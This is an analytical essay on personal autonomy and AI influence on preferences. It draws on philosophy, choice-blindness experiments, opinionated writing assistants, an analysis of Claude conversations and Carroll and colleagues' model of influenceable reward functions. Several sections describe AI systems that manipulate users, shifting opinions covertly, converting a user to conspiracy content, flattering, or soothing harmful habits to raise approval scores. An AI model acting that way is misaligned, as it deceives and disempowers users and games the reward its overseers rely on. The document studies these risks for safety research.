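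Enoch's main example comes from John Stuart Mill, who condemned Mormon polygamy in *On Liberty* (1859) but thought the state should not forcibly prevent it, because the women took part voluntarily. Enoch criticises Mill for treating that as decisive. A woman who wants to become a man's third wife may want it because of injustices she grew up with. If so, her choice does not express her own commitments in the way that normally gives us a reason to respect it. Enoch calls this conclusion dangerous, and says it removes one reason for the state to keep out without giving it a reason to step in. Intervention is expensive and often goes wrong. The woman's sovereignty also still counts against it, because overruling her would deny her the final say about her own marriage.

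Moreover, officials often cannot tell whether her preference is adaptive. She may think, correctly, that being a third wife is better than the life her community gives unmarried women. Forbidding the marriage would then take away her best option and leave the rest of her situation unchanged. But her consent does not justify that situation, because she agreed to marry rather than stay single without agreeing to have only those two options.

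Enoch thinks the loss of autonomy is easier to see when a person wants help. We have some reason to help a friend with a project even if we think it slightly misguided, because it is part of how he is making his life. That reason is weaker if the project grew out of injustices towards him. Similarly, Ada's friends should accept her refusals in every history, but if she asks them to help her cancel a long-planned holiday with the group, they have less reason to help in (b) than in (a).

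Rosa Terlazzo (2016) wanted to describe adaptive preferences respectfully. Telling an oppressed woman that her preferences are not really hers can sound like one more insult. As Enoch reports, Terlazzo emphasises that the fault lies in the woman's situation and not in her, and denies that a lack of autonomy justifies coercion. Both assess how a preference was formed rather than its content, but Terlazzo looks at how good the person's options were at the time, while Enoch looks for injustice. Her standard seems to fit the man in the drought better than Enoch's does.

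Quante presumes that people are autonomous until someone raises a specific doubt, which spares them from having to defend their tastes to every sceptic. This presumption would also limit how often we discount people's preferences if Enoch's theory turns out to apply widely. Enoch concedes that on some views of justice, many of our preferences will be less than fully autonomous, but he regards this as a fact about politics rather than a flaw in his account. Under Quante's presumption, a critic could not discount what a particular woman says she wants merely on the grounds that society is sexist. The critic would need some reason to think that sexism produced that preference.

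The presumption is weak against the most successful covert influences, because they leave no specific reason for doubt. Ada's friends have no evidence of manipulation until someone finds the chatbot's logs. So it should matter who relies on the presumption. The developer should not be able to use it, because the developer has had the logs all along, but it rightly protects Ada from friends who would like to explain away her opinion of them.

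### Earlier preferences and later ones

When we have good reason to doubt a person's current preference, we need something else to go by, and an obvious candidate is what the person wanted before. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes one case that supports this approach and another that casts doubt on it. In the first, someone at one o'clock would most like to spend five minutes on social media, would rather not log on than stay for thirty minutes, and knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty. Afterwards he will return to his original ranking. Most of us side with his earlier preference. In the second case, he is deciding whether to adopt a child. He now prefers his friends and the evening club he helps to run, but he knows that as a parent he would prefer raising the child. It is much less clear here that the earlier preference should win.

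Pettigrew suggests that we judge the cases differently because the first change lasts only while the person is in a certain situation, whereas the second is lasting and comes from a profound change in his life. This distinction does not help with manipulation or oppression, which can also change someone profoundly and permanently. Always holding people to their earlier plans would also give too much power to what Pettigrew calls "the dead hand of the past". Ada would be unable to leave her friends even in history (a), where she thought the decision through. The hungry woman may have no earlier preference to go back to, because she has lived with the custom since birth.

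Another proposal Pettigrew considers is to ask which set of preferences the person would prefer to have. But the new parent will probably approve of his new preferences, just as he now approves of his old ones, so the same question arises about these higher-order preferences. Pettigrew also repeats Friedman's question of why higher-order preferences should have priority.

His own solution treats a person as a series of selves, each with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much that self values it. The self who has to decide uses a weighted average of them all:

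U(outcome) = w₁u₁(outcome) + w₂u₂(outcome) + … + wₙuₙ(outcome)

Here each u is one self's utility function, each w is the weight that self receives, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the earlier Ada gives 8 to an evening with friends and 3 to one with the chatbot, while the present Ada gives them 2 and 7. With equal weights, both evenings score 5, and any change in the weights breaks the tie. Pettigrew asks how to set the weights. A historical condition could partly answer this by giving less weight to a self whose preferences came from the chatbot's remarks. Without some such condition, the method favours whoever influences a person first. If each month of Ada's life counted as one self, a chatbot that changed her preferences at twenty would have most of her later selves favouring what it led her to prefer.

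This method is for someone making her own decisions. If Ada's friends used it to decide for her how she will spend Friday, they would take away her final say, whatever weights they chose.

### Restoring the conditions for reflection

Colburn imagines a woman who once wanted to run her company. Her workplace is thoroughly sexist, and in response she lowers her ambitions until she sincerely prefers a less powerful job. Suppose the top job opens up and she does not apply. The board could go by her earlier preference and appoint her anyway, which would be absurd. It could instead go by her present preference and leave her alone. This respects her final say, but the board might then cite her contentment as evidence that it treats women fairly, even though its unfair treatment of them helped produce that contentment.

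The board could also give her present preference less weight. That is reasonable if the question is whether she would enjoy the job or whether the company is fair to her. As a general policy, however, it would be perverse, because the worse an institution had treated people, the less their preferences would count in its decisions. Discounting a preference is therefore safer when it limits what the powerful can infer from a person's approval than when it limits her say over her own life. It also leaves open what should replace the preference.

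The remaining option is to change the conditions and ask her again. The board could deal with the sexism, make sure she has worked with women in senior posts, tell her it would welcome her application, and accept her answer. It would not have to guess what she really wants. Enoch's view allows for this, since he thinks a person can make an unjustly formed preference her own by later endorsing it autonomously, though she may first have to understand what was wrong with how she acquired it. He adds that her motives for endorsing it should not come from the same injustice, so asking her again after only a few days would achieve very little.

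Some people cannot wait for restoration. The hungry woman may fall ill long before anyone has reformed her village's customs or she has had a real chance to think about them. Others can still help her without overruling her. An aid agency could supply enough food for her to eat without depriving anyone of a second helping, or serve meals to women at the clinic, where eating takes nothing from her sons. If she still refuses to eat, the agency will have to weigh her health against her right to decide for herself. If she eats, the agency will have learned that she went hungry only so that her family would have enough.

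## Whether people notice and reject attitudes produced in them

Asking people again under better conditions helps only if they can recognise which of their attitudes someone else produced, or would give up those attitudes on learning where they came from. Christman's and Colburn's tests also depend on how people would respond to that information. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) describe a common expectation that a victim of manipulation will feel "played" when she thinks it over, if she notices any change.

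Psychologists have tested parts of this expectation. Some experiments test whether people notice that an opinion is not the one they just expressed. Others test whether people return to their earlier opinion once they learn that something biased influenced them.

### Defending the opposite answer

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 passers-by in a park a questionnaire on a clipboard. About half of them rated 12 general moral principles, and the rest rated 12 issues then in the Swedish news, on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). When participants folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, a slip carrying some of the statements stuck to a patch of glue there, exposing altered statements underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared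 to have strongly agreed that it should be allowed to. The experimenters then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which the altered statements had reversed.

Participants failed to detect just over half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one, even though detection included saying afterwards that a particular statement had felt wrong. Those who noticed a reversal usually assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Participants were more likely to notice reversals of more extreme answers, but they still missed nearly a third of those at the very ends of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than others.

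Many participants also defended the reversed answers well. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing which answers the experimenters had altered. They agreed that 53% of the participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Explanations of accepted reversals matched the reversed answers at least as closely as explanations of unaltered answers matched those answers. So if Ada fluently and sincerely explains to her friends why she finds them draining, they learn very little about how she came to think so.

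This phenomenon, which Hall and colleagues call choice blindness, is still very different from what happened to Beth. The participants held their new opinions for a few minutes before the experimenters revealed the trick. Hall and colleagues suggest that the reversed attitudes might otherwise have lasted, but the experiment did not test this. They also suggest, more charitably, that being ready to argue the other side of a complicated issue shows an openness that rigid people lack. Some participants may simply have trusted what looked like their own record of their views.

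*Depolarizing American voters* supports this last explanation. In two experiments, the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans false feedback about their political attitudes. Voters corrected only 12% of the altered answers in the first experiment, which used a magic trick, but 41% in the second. The experiments differed in several other ways, including the number of alterations and whether people explained their answers in speech or writing, but the researchers suggest that plausibility may have mattered. Nobody expects a paper questionnaire to change by itself, so voters in the first experiment had to conclude either that the answers were their real views or that they had made several large mistakes. The second procedure seemed less magical, and people are used to computers malfunctioning.

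If this is right, people reject an attitude more readily when they have a believable account of how it could have come from outside them. This supports Christman's proposal to give the person an adequate description of the attitude's history. Asking Ada whether her view of her friends feels like her own is a much weaker test than showing her the logs.

People may also have doubts that they cannot explain. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) tested responses to political statements in Argentina, face to face and online. Participants were less confident in the altered answers than in the others, even when they had not detected the alteration. This could be a faint version of the feeling that Christman includes in alienation. But it is not a dependable sign, because Hall and colleagues found no such loss of confidence in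 an earlier experiment on choices of jam and tea. In Argentina the altered answers also left people's voting intentions unchanged, unlike in earlier Swedish research. So a person may accept and defend an answer that has little effect on what she does later.

### Writing with a biased assistant

In choice blindness experiments, people learn about the influence only at the end. Experiments with biased writing assistants are closer to Ada's case. The assistant offers remarks that people can read, use or ignore, and researchers can tell some participants about its bias before asking for their views.

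*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes an early experiment of this kind. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants did not notice the assistant's bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, explained that people who write with such a tool feel they are expressing their own thoughts with some help. The researchers expected the change in opinion to be temporary and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising, but they later sent participants an explanation of the experiment, with a link to a balanced summary of arguments about social media. The 1,469 people who completed this debriefing took a median of 109 seconds. The debriefing was meant to inform participants, and a later study tested whether such information undoes the change.

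*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and others, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone. Others wrote with an AI assistant that suggested passages of about 24 words favouring the tests, which they could accept by pressing a key. A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote alone. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who never accepted a suggestion.

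In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who used the assistant again moved towards its position, while those of people who wrote without it did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others right after they finished writing. Neither measure reduced the shift, which Williams-Ceci said surprised the team very much.

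Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of users considered its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". This may help explain why the warnings failed. A participant could accept that the assistant was biased and still think it had not swayed her. The researchers had her earlier answer, and showing it to her would have been a much stronger test than warning her about the assistant.

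Some participants may also have kept their new opinions for good reasons. One suggestion opposed the death penalty as a violation of the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Someone who had never considered that argument could find it convincing, know where she got it, and pass Christman's test. But arguments cannot be the whole explanation, because reading them in a list had less effect. Williams-Ceci mentions that people may also adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have one side's points fresher in their minds. The last effect might well fade in a few days, and the experiments measured only short-term change.

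Warnings sometimes make people more resistant to persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT. All of them disagreed with the consensus among economists, and the researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for that consensus truthfully. ChatGPT was less persuasive to participants who had first read that its training data favoured sources from the opposing party.

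This result supports tests like Christman's less than it seems to, because the warning made people more resistant to a truthful argument for what most economists think, and it did so by appealing to their distrust of the other party. People who learn the source of a belief may therefore wrongly reject it as well as wrongly keep it. Christman requires people to reflect in a variety of conditions, but this would not remove the effects of a party loyalty that is present in all of them.

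### Regret in conversations with Claude

These experiments lasted minutes and used opinions the researchers chose. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for unwanted influence in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had language models classify the conversations, after checking that the main classifier's ratings were close to human ones.

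They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less true to her own values, or her actions less in keeping with those values. They take values to be deep principles that guide a person across many situations and that each person has to discover for herself. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She knows the forest matters ecologically, but while talking to a chatbot she comes under pressure, without realising it, to think that economic needs should come first. Her judgement about the forest is then inauthentic because it does not reflect what she values.

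This standard works when a chatbot distorts a person's judgement but not her deeper values. If the chatbot slowly changed those values as well, her judgement would match them again. The definition would then need something like a historical condition to determine whether the new values were hers, and it has none.

Users' values are also seldom clear from transcripts, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for distortion. For value judgements, this potential arises when users hand moral questions over to the AI. The researchers rated it as moderate if a user regularly asked Claude to decide matters such as whether she was a good person, and as severe if she systematically relied on it for moral judgement. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for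 at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Some of these conversations resemble Ada's history (b). Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. Users usually accepted these verdicts without objecting, and some ended relationships because of them. Unlike Ada, the users had nearly always asked for a verdict.

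The researchers looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as regret or resentment later in the same conversation. In the December sample they detected no distorted value judgements, but they found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations. Typically, a user had sent someone a message Claude had drafted and then came back with remarks such as "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

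Sharma and colleagues warn that this method would miss many cases, because people may regret something without telling Claude or take years to realise what happened. It also relies mainly on the user to reject her own judgement, so it would miss cases in which a chatbot had changed her standards too. False beliefs are easier to identify without the user's help. The researchers found signs that users had adopted them in 0.048% of conversations, and most of those users went on believing them.

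Regret is also an imperfect sign of alienation. The messages that users disowned had often led to a quarrel or a rejection. If the same words had won back her partner, a user might have thought Claude had finally helped her say what she meant.

The team studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average where users seemed to have made distorted value judgements or taken distorted actions, partly because those cases were often identified by the users' regret. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated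 a more cautious reply. They still give developers who train systems on user approval a reason for concern.

### Which state of a patient to follow

People who regret a message usually assume that they are judging better now than when they sent it. For one patient in the Netherlands, the question of when he was judging better had serious consequences. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a case report by Albert Leentjens and others, describes a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. Three years earlier, surgeons had implanted electrodes in his brain to relieve his symptoms by electrical stimulation, but the stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but he could no longer leave his bed. They found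 no setting that avoided both problems.

The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, clear-minded but severely disabled, or on a psychiatric ward with stimulation, manic but able to move about and look after himself. The doctors considered him competent to decide only when he was not being stimulated, so they asked him then. He chose stimulation, and they had him legally committed to the ward in accordance with his wishes.

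The doctors followed the wishes the patient expressed while competent, so they did not have to decide in which state his values were authentic. The report does not describe him wanting opposite things with the stimulator on and off. Philosophers have disagreed about what his choice meant, as Richter (2026) explains in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*. Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he may have felt authentic under stimulation and alienated from his life without it. Richter objects that this is speculative, since it would need the patient's own testimony to support it. Walter Glannon saw a paradox in an autonomous decision that would deprive the man of his autonomy.

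Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, a Dutch article on the ethics of treating psychiatric disorders with deep brain stimulation, note that divorce or bereavement can also change someone's sense of who he is. They think it matters most whether patients experience the change as disruptive or liberating. This test is close to Christman's question about alienation, and it has the same weakness if the treatment affects the answer. A manic man, for example, may find his mania liberating. The Dutch patient's choice deserves more trust than the manic man's verdict, because he made it when the stimulation was not affecting his judgement. In this respect he resembles the woman who pays a hypnotist to remove her fear of spiders, although he agreed to lose his competence as well as to have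 his attitudes changed.

Competence would not have settled the matter if stimulation had changed his values but left his judgement intact. Richter imagines a patient who starts to treat everyone badly and feels authentic doing so. He thinks removing the device would intrude too far on the patient's autonomy, even if the patient had asked beforehand for it to be removed after a grave personality change. That seems a reasonable view of who should make the final decision about surgery, but it doesn't make the patient's approval good evidence that the treatment has gone well.

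### Reflecting for longer, and with better records

A warning before an essay is far less than the long, well-informed reflection Christman had in mind. Williams-Ceci's participants might have disowned their new opinions if they had spent a week thinking about them with their earlier answers in front of them. The experiments therefore do not refute Christman's definition, but they make it much harder to guess what someone would conclude after such reflection, because the signs an observer would normally use are unreliable. People may defend an attitude fluently, consider its source balanced and show no regret even when the influence has worked.

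Ada's friends would do better to reflect with her than to predict what she would conclude. They could show her the logs and messages she wrote about her friends before she had the chatbot, and ask her to reflect on them several times over a month. The earlier messages would show her that her view had changed, which a warning about the chatbot would not. Naaman takes a similar precaution in his own work by writing down his thoughts before he turns to AI.

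The choice blindness experiments suggest that Ada should also be careful about whose record of her old views she relies on. People tend to accept what looks like a record of their own views, so whoever keeps the record can influence their reflection. If the chatbot's developer supplied a summary of Ada's old opinions, she might recognise herself in it even if it was inaccurate. Her own messages, still on her friends' phones, would be a safer record.

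Even if the test could be carried out perfectly, people could still dispute whether it defines authenticity correctly. De Marco (2019), in *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life*, discusses a version that Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman apply to responsibility after brain stimulation. They imagine Jane, a generous woman whom a neurosurgeon secretly makes miserly, and who now approves of her miserliness. The surgeon might also ensure that she will not repudiate it, whatever she learns about its origin. Sharp and Wasserman reply that she has then lost a capacity she needs for adequate reflection, so she still fails the test.

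De Marco answers with the case of Sadie, whose surgeon is more subtle. The surgeon leaves her able to reject her miserliness because of its origin, and only weakens her dislike of being altered this way. She might resent the operation, but she would not feel alienated from the result under any of the test's conditions. She therefore passes, although she still seems less than fully responsible for her miserly acts. Objecting that the surgeon planned her reaction doesn't help, because a storm like Natalie's could have had the same effect. De Marco therefore prefers a bypassing view.

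More evidence about how people react would not settle this disagreement, because De Marco already assumes that Sadie would never disown her miserliness.

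## How relying on endorsement can reward changing it

A surgeon adjusted the standard by which Sadie would judge her miserliness, so she doesn't feel alienated from it. A value learner could have a similar effect without anyone planning it. A system rewarded for people's approval can earn more reward by doing what they approve of, but also by changing what they approve of.

Suppose the developer of Ada's chatbot stops rewarding it for long conversations and instead rewards it when users say, after some thought, that they are glad they spent their evenings as they did. In history (b), Ada would say she was glad, so the developer would be rewarding the chatbot for the remarks about her friends.

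### A reward function that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this problem mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system acts step by step and a fixed reward function scores each step. In their version the scores depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The model has five parts:

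- S is the set of possible states of the world, and s is one of them.
- Θ is the set of states of mind the person could be in, and θ is one of them. It includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the system, and a is one of them.
- T is the transition function. Given the present s and θ and the system's action a, it gives the probability of each possible next s and next θ.
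- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward, which is the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to action a when it takes the world from s to s′.

Influence enters the model through T, because the action helps determine the person's next state of mind. The θ attached to R matters because people in one state of mind can evaluate what happens to them in another. A sober man may not want his friends to give him his car keys when he is drunk, even if he asks for them.

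The steps are numbered t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and H is the number of steps. The person's state of mind is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end.

Carroll and colleagues take a person's reward function to be whatever the best available method for learning people's evaluations would yield for her now, so it may reflect a passing mood or a false belief as well as a settled preference. They also assume that the system knows how she would evaluate everything in every state of mind she could reach, and how each action would change her. This assumption is unrealistic, but it strengthens their argument because it means that the problems in their examples do not come from misunderstanding her and could not be prevented by asking her more careful questions.

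### Bob and the conspiracy content

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. If it shows him the content, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step; otherwise, he keeps or returns to his original state of mind. The original Bob never wants to see this content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to stop being one. Because these preferences conflict, no way of treating Bob is best by both.

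Showing Bob the content scores −100 by his original standards and +100 by his new ones. For doing nothing, the totals here use +10 by his original standards and −100 by his new ones. Those two values come from another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, which they describe as mathematically identical to Bob's.

To get a total, the designers add up the scores for all the steps:

R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

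They still have to decide which θ to use. Suppose they score each step by the attitudes Bob has at that step. Over two steps, showing him the content gives −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing gives 10 + 10 = 20, so the system does nothing. Over three steps, showing him the content gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and doing nothing gives 30, so converting Bob becomes the best plan. If doing nothing scored 0 per step instead of 10, the two plans would tie over two steps, and showing him the content would still score higher over three.

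The designers could instead score every step by Bob's final attitudes, or by his initial ones. The table compares the three objectives, assuming that Bob starts in his original state of mind and that "influence" means showing him the content at every step.

| Attitudes used to score each step | Do nothing, two steps | Influence, two steps | Do nothing, three steps | Influence, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
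| Bob's at that step (θₜ) | 20 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end (θ_H) | 20 | 200 | 30 | 300 |
| Bob's at the start (θ₀) | 20 | −200 | 30 | −300 |

### Scoring by the attitudes of the moment

If people judge each moment as they live through it, which seems natural, the original Bob can object only once. After that, a Bob who likes the content scores every step. A stronger objection only delays the result. If the first showing scored −1,000 instead of −100, influencing him would still have the higher total from the thirteenth step. Recommender systems that plan ahead to maximize clicks use roughly this kind of scoring, because each click comes from the user as she is at the time.

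Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for settings where every action has a predictable effect and the person cannot change back. Suppose the changed person would give a higher long-run average score than the unchanged person ever could. Then a system that scores each moment by her attitudes at that moment, and plans far enough ahead, will change her.

One could object that the original Bob's score is too mild. If he foresees years as a conspiracy theorist, perhaps his objection should grow with the number of steps, so that later enjoyment never outweighs it. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. If the original Bob is allowed to adjust his score to get the outcome he wants, the converted Bob can raise his in response, and neither has a reason to stop.

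A bolder defence is that, if the scores are right, conversion is good for Bob overall. This assumes that a point of the original Bob's distress equals a point of the converted Bob's satisfaction, although the learner obtained the two scores from him in different states of mind. In another example, doing nothing scores 5 and influencing a person scores 0 by her original standards, while by her altered standards they score 25 and 20. In both states of mind, she would rather the system did nothing. Yet if points count equally across the two states, the best plan over three steps is to influence her twice and then stop, which scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while leaving her alone scores 15. A chatbot's flattery might work like this if it put a user in such a good mood that she gave everything higher marks, including the flattery she would still rather do without.

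### Scoring by final attitudes

People often judge better once they know how things turned out, which is a reason to use their final attitudes. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training language models on human ratings, because the raters judge an answer after they have read it. For Bob the results are worse than before, because his original objection no longer counts toward the total, so converting him raises the total even if there is only one step.

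They give a less dramatic example about Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her later satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries raises her satisfaction more than continually encouraging her to eat well. It therefore soothes her and supports her bad habits. She ends up truly satisfied, though at the start she would have been horrified by this outcome. If the developers surveyed her at the end, she would endorse what the assistant did.

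Some experimental evidence suggests that training on approval can go wrong in this direction. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk from October 2024, Carroll described training a model to get a thumbs-up from users, starting from one that had already had safety training. Its reward went up, but in rare cases it behaved harmfully, for instance towards a user whose stored profile mentioned a methamphetamine addiction. This shows that a rising approval score can hide harm to a few vulnerable people, though it doesn't show that the model changed anyone's second-order attitudes. Sharma and colleagues' finding about highly rated conversations with Claude also suggests that high approval can hide harm.

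### Scoring by initial attitudes, and lock-in

If the designers use only Bob's initial attitudes, the system gains nothing by changing his standards, since his new standards don't count toward the total. It leaves the original Bob alone, which seems right. But suppose Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences. Over three steps, showing him the content would then score 300, and doing nothing would score −300. If he later lost interest, the highest-scoring plan would be to convert him again, against his wishes at the time.

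Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, meaning that the system unnaturally keeps a person in one state of mind. For example, a therapy chatbot might learn what a client called Charlie wants at a time when he approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would then encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Using initial attitudes doesn't always remove the incentive to change people either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that judges outcomes by this initial ambition will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant doesn't count his hatred and keeps encouraging him. It has changed his attitudes as a side effect of giving him what he used to want.

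Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, recommends that models track each user's preferences as they evolve, which is an obvious remedy for lock-in. She counts lock-in and manipulation among the risks of personalisation but thinks developers can manage them. She sees the main difficulty as telling stable preferences from passing noise. Testing for stability would not help with Bob, though, because his new preference is as stable as his old one for as long as the system keeps showing him the content. Carroll and colleagues point out that regular updates can also fail to undo lock-in, because a person whom the system has kept in one state of mind may say again that he wants to stay there.

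### Asking Bob whether he approves

The scores so far do not distinguish what Bob wants from whether he approves of wanting it. A designer who had read Frankfurt might hope drawing this distinction would protect Bob. In Carroll and colleagues' model, people can object to being changed only indirectly, through the scores they give to actions. The paper suggests that letting people evaluate the change itself might capture autonomy better. The following extension to second-order attitudes is the present author's.

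Bob's state of mind has two parts, his first-order preference about conspiracy content and his second-order attitude towards that preference. At each step, he tells the learner whether he approves of what he now wants. His score counts as before if he approves and as 0 if he doesn't. At the start, Bob dislikes the content and approves of disliking it. The first showing makes him want more, but he is ashamed of wanting it. The second portrays believers as brave people who think for themselves, which makes him proud of wanting the content.

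The first showing scores −100. The second scores 0, because Bob wants the content but disapproves of wanting it. Every later showing scores +100. Over three steps the total is 0, compared with 30 for doing nothing. Over four steps it is 100, compared with 40. Showing the content therefore outscores doing nothing from four steps onward, one step later than it would without the question about approval.

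The endorsement question does work against cruder influence. If nothing the system shows Bob makes him proud, he stays in much the same position as the unwilling addict. The total then stays at −100 however long the system continues, so starting is never worthwhile. But if the system can choose between content that gives Bob a craving and content that also changes what he approves of, only the second can now earn a reward. Adding the question may therefore have produced a system that changes more of Bob than the old one did.

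Asking about third-order attitudes would not solve the problem. If Bob also had to approve of his pride, and the system needed one more showing to bring that about, influencing him would become the better strategy at five steps instead of four. Each further level raises that threshold only a little, and a system that deals with people for years has more than enough steps to reach it.

The learner records Bob's resistance at the first step, which is roughly what Christman's 1991 test is based on. Resistance alone decides the result of that test, but the learner treats it only as a penalty that later approval can outweigh.

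Using Bob's initial second-order attitude would protect him, because his new preference would never count. The same approach would serve the wife in Friedman's example much less well. She wished she had no disobedient preferences, and a learner that took that wish as its permanent standard would discount her reluctance to wash the dishes, even after she had changed her mind about obedience.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds on the changing-reward model and runs into a similar difficulty. It divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and values. One of its requirements, reflective endorsement, is that the person should not be too dissatisfied with what happened, judging by her final preferences. A system that converts Bob meets this requirement easily. Another requirement, inner coherence, limits how much the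 layers of a person's preferences conflict over time. This counts against a system that gives Bob a craving he is ashamed of. However, the conflict ends once his identity and values change too, so a system can limit the total conflict by changing them quickly. Kanwal and Tran also separately limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences.

### The same numbers for Bob and Diana

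Carroll and colleagues describe an example they call mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she doesn't want a nudge and scores it −100. Once a nudge has got her moving, she scores nudges +100, including those given when she is too tired to want them. Every number matches Bob's, so any objective that uses only the numbers will treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would welcome the trainer's influence on Diana and object to the system's influence on Bob.

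Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if there is one right way to act in each case, the mathematical structure may not reveal it. A designer who must choose one objective for a system that might meet either Bob or Diana will get one of them wrong. Carroll and colleagues do not insist on the verdict about Diana, since she may be right to want to be left alone. Their argument requires only that the two cases might call for different treatment.

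A critic could say that the description is incomplete, and that a better one would include whatever distinguishes the two cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this incompleteness, but reply that including everything relevant would be very hard for designers of a system that interacts with people in many kinds of situations. An objective in their model can depend on the whole record of what happened, including every action and every state of mind, so it could include a historical condition. Designers would still have to decide what that condition should be.

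None of this refutes the structural view. Frankfurt could say that the converted Bob's preference and the energised Diana's are both their own, provided each is wholehearted about it. But the model adds a practical worry to the philosophical one. If manipulated agents like those in Mele's science-fiction stories are rare, a theory that misjudges a few of them might still be a good guide to everyone else. A learner that followed the structural view while also influencing people, however, could earn its reward by producing more manipulated agents.

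The comparison with Diana also shows precisely why a record of someone's attitudes is not enough. Ada could pass through the same states of mind in the same order in histories (a) and (b), so a learner that stored only those states could not tell the histories apart. Adding the system's actions helps only if the record describes them well enough. In Bob's case, the action's label in the model is "influence", and the numbers would be the same if the content were sound evidence of a real cover-up.

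Even a full transcript can fail to show what was wrong with the chatbot's remarks, which is that they did not depend on what Ada's friends were like. This is a property of how the chatbot chooses what to say, which Carroll and colleagues call its policy, rather than of any single conversation. The developer could test for it by giving the chatbot descriptions of good friends and seeing whether it disparaged them too.

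## Ways to build a historical condition into a learner

A test with invented good friends checks one chatbot for one fault. A general historical condition would have to be part of the learner's objective, or of the limits on what it may do, in a form a machine can calculate. Researchers have proposed several such conditions since 2020. The comparisons below with philosophers' conditions and the verdicts on Ada are this report's own.

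### Attitudes the person would have had anyway

A learner gains nothing by changing someone's standards if its designers score it by standards it could not affect. To find such standards, Carroll and colleagues imagine an inaction policy, written π_noop, under which the system does nothing at every step. The person's attitudes would still change over time, and the objective they call natural shifts reward uses those attitudes in place of her actual ones. The system looks for the policy that maximises

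E[ Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen. At each step t, the system works out the probability that the person would have been in each state of mind θ if the system had done nothing, and weights that state's score by that probability.

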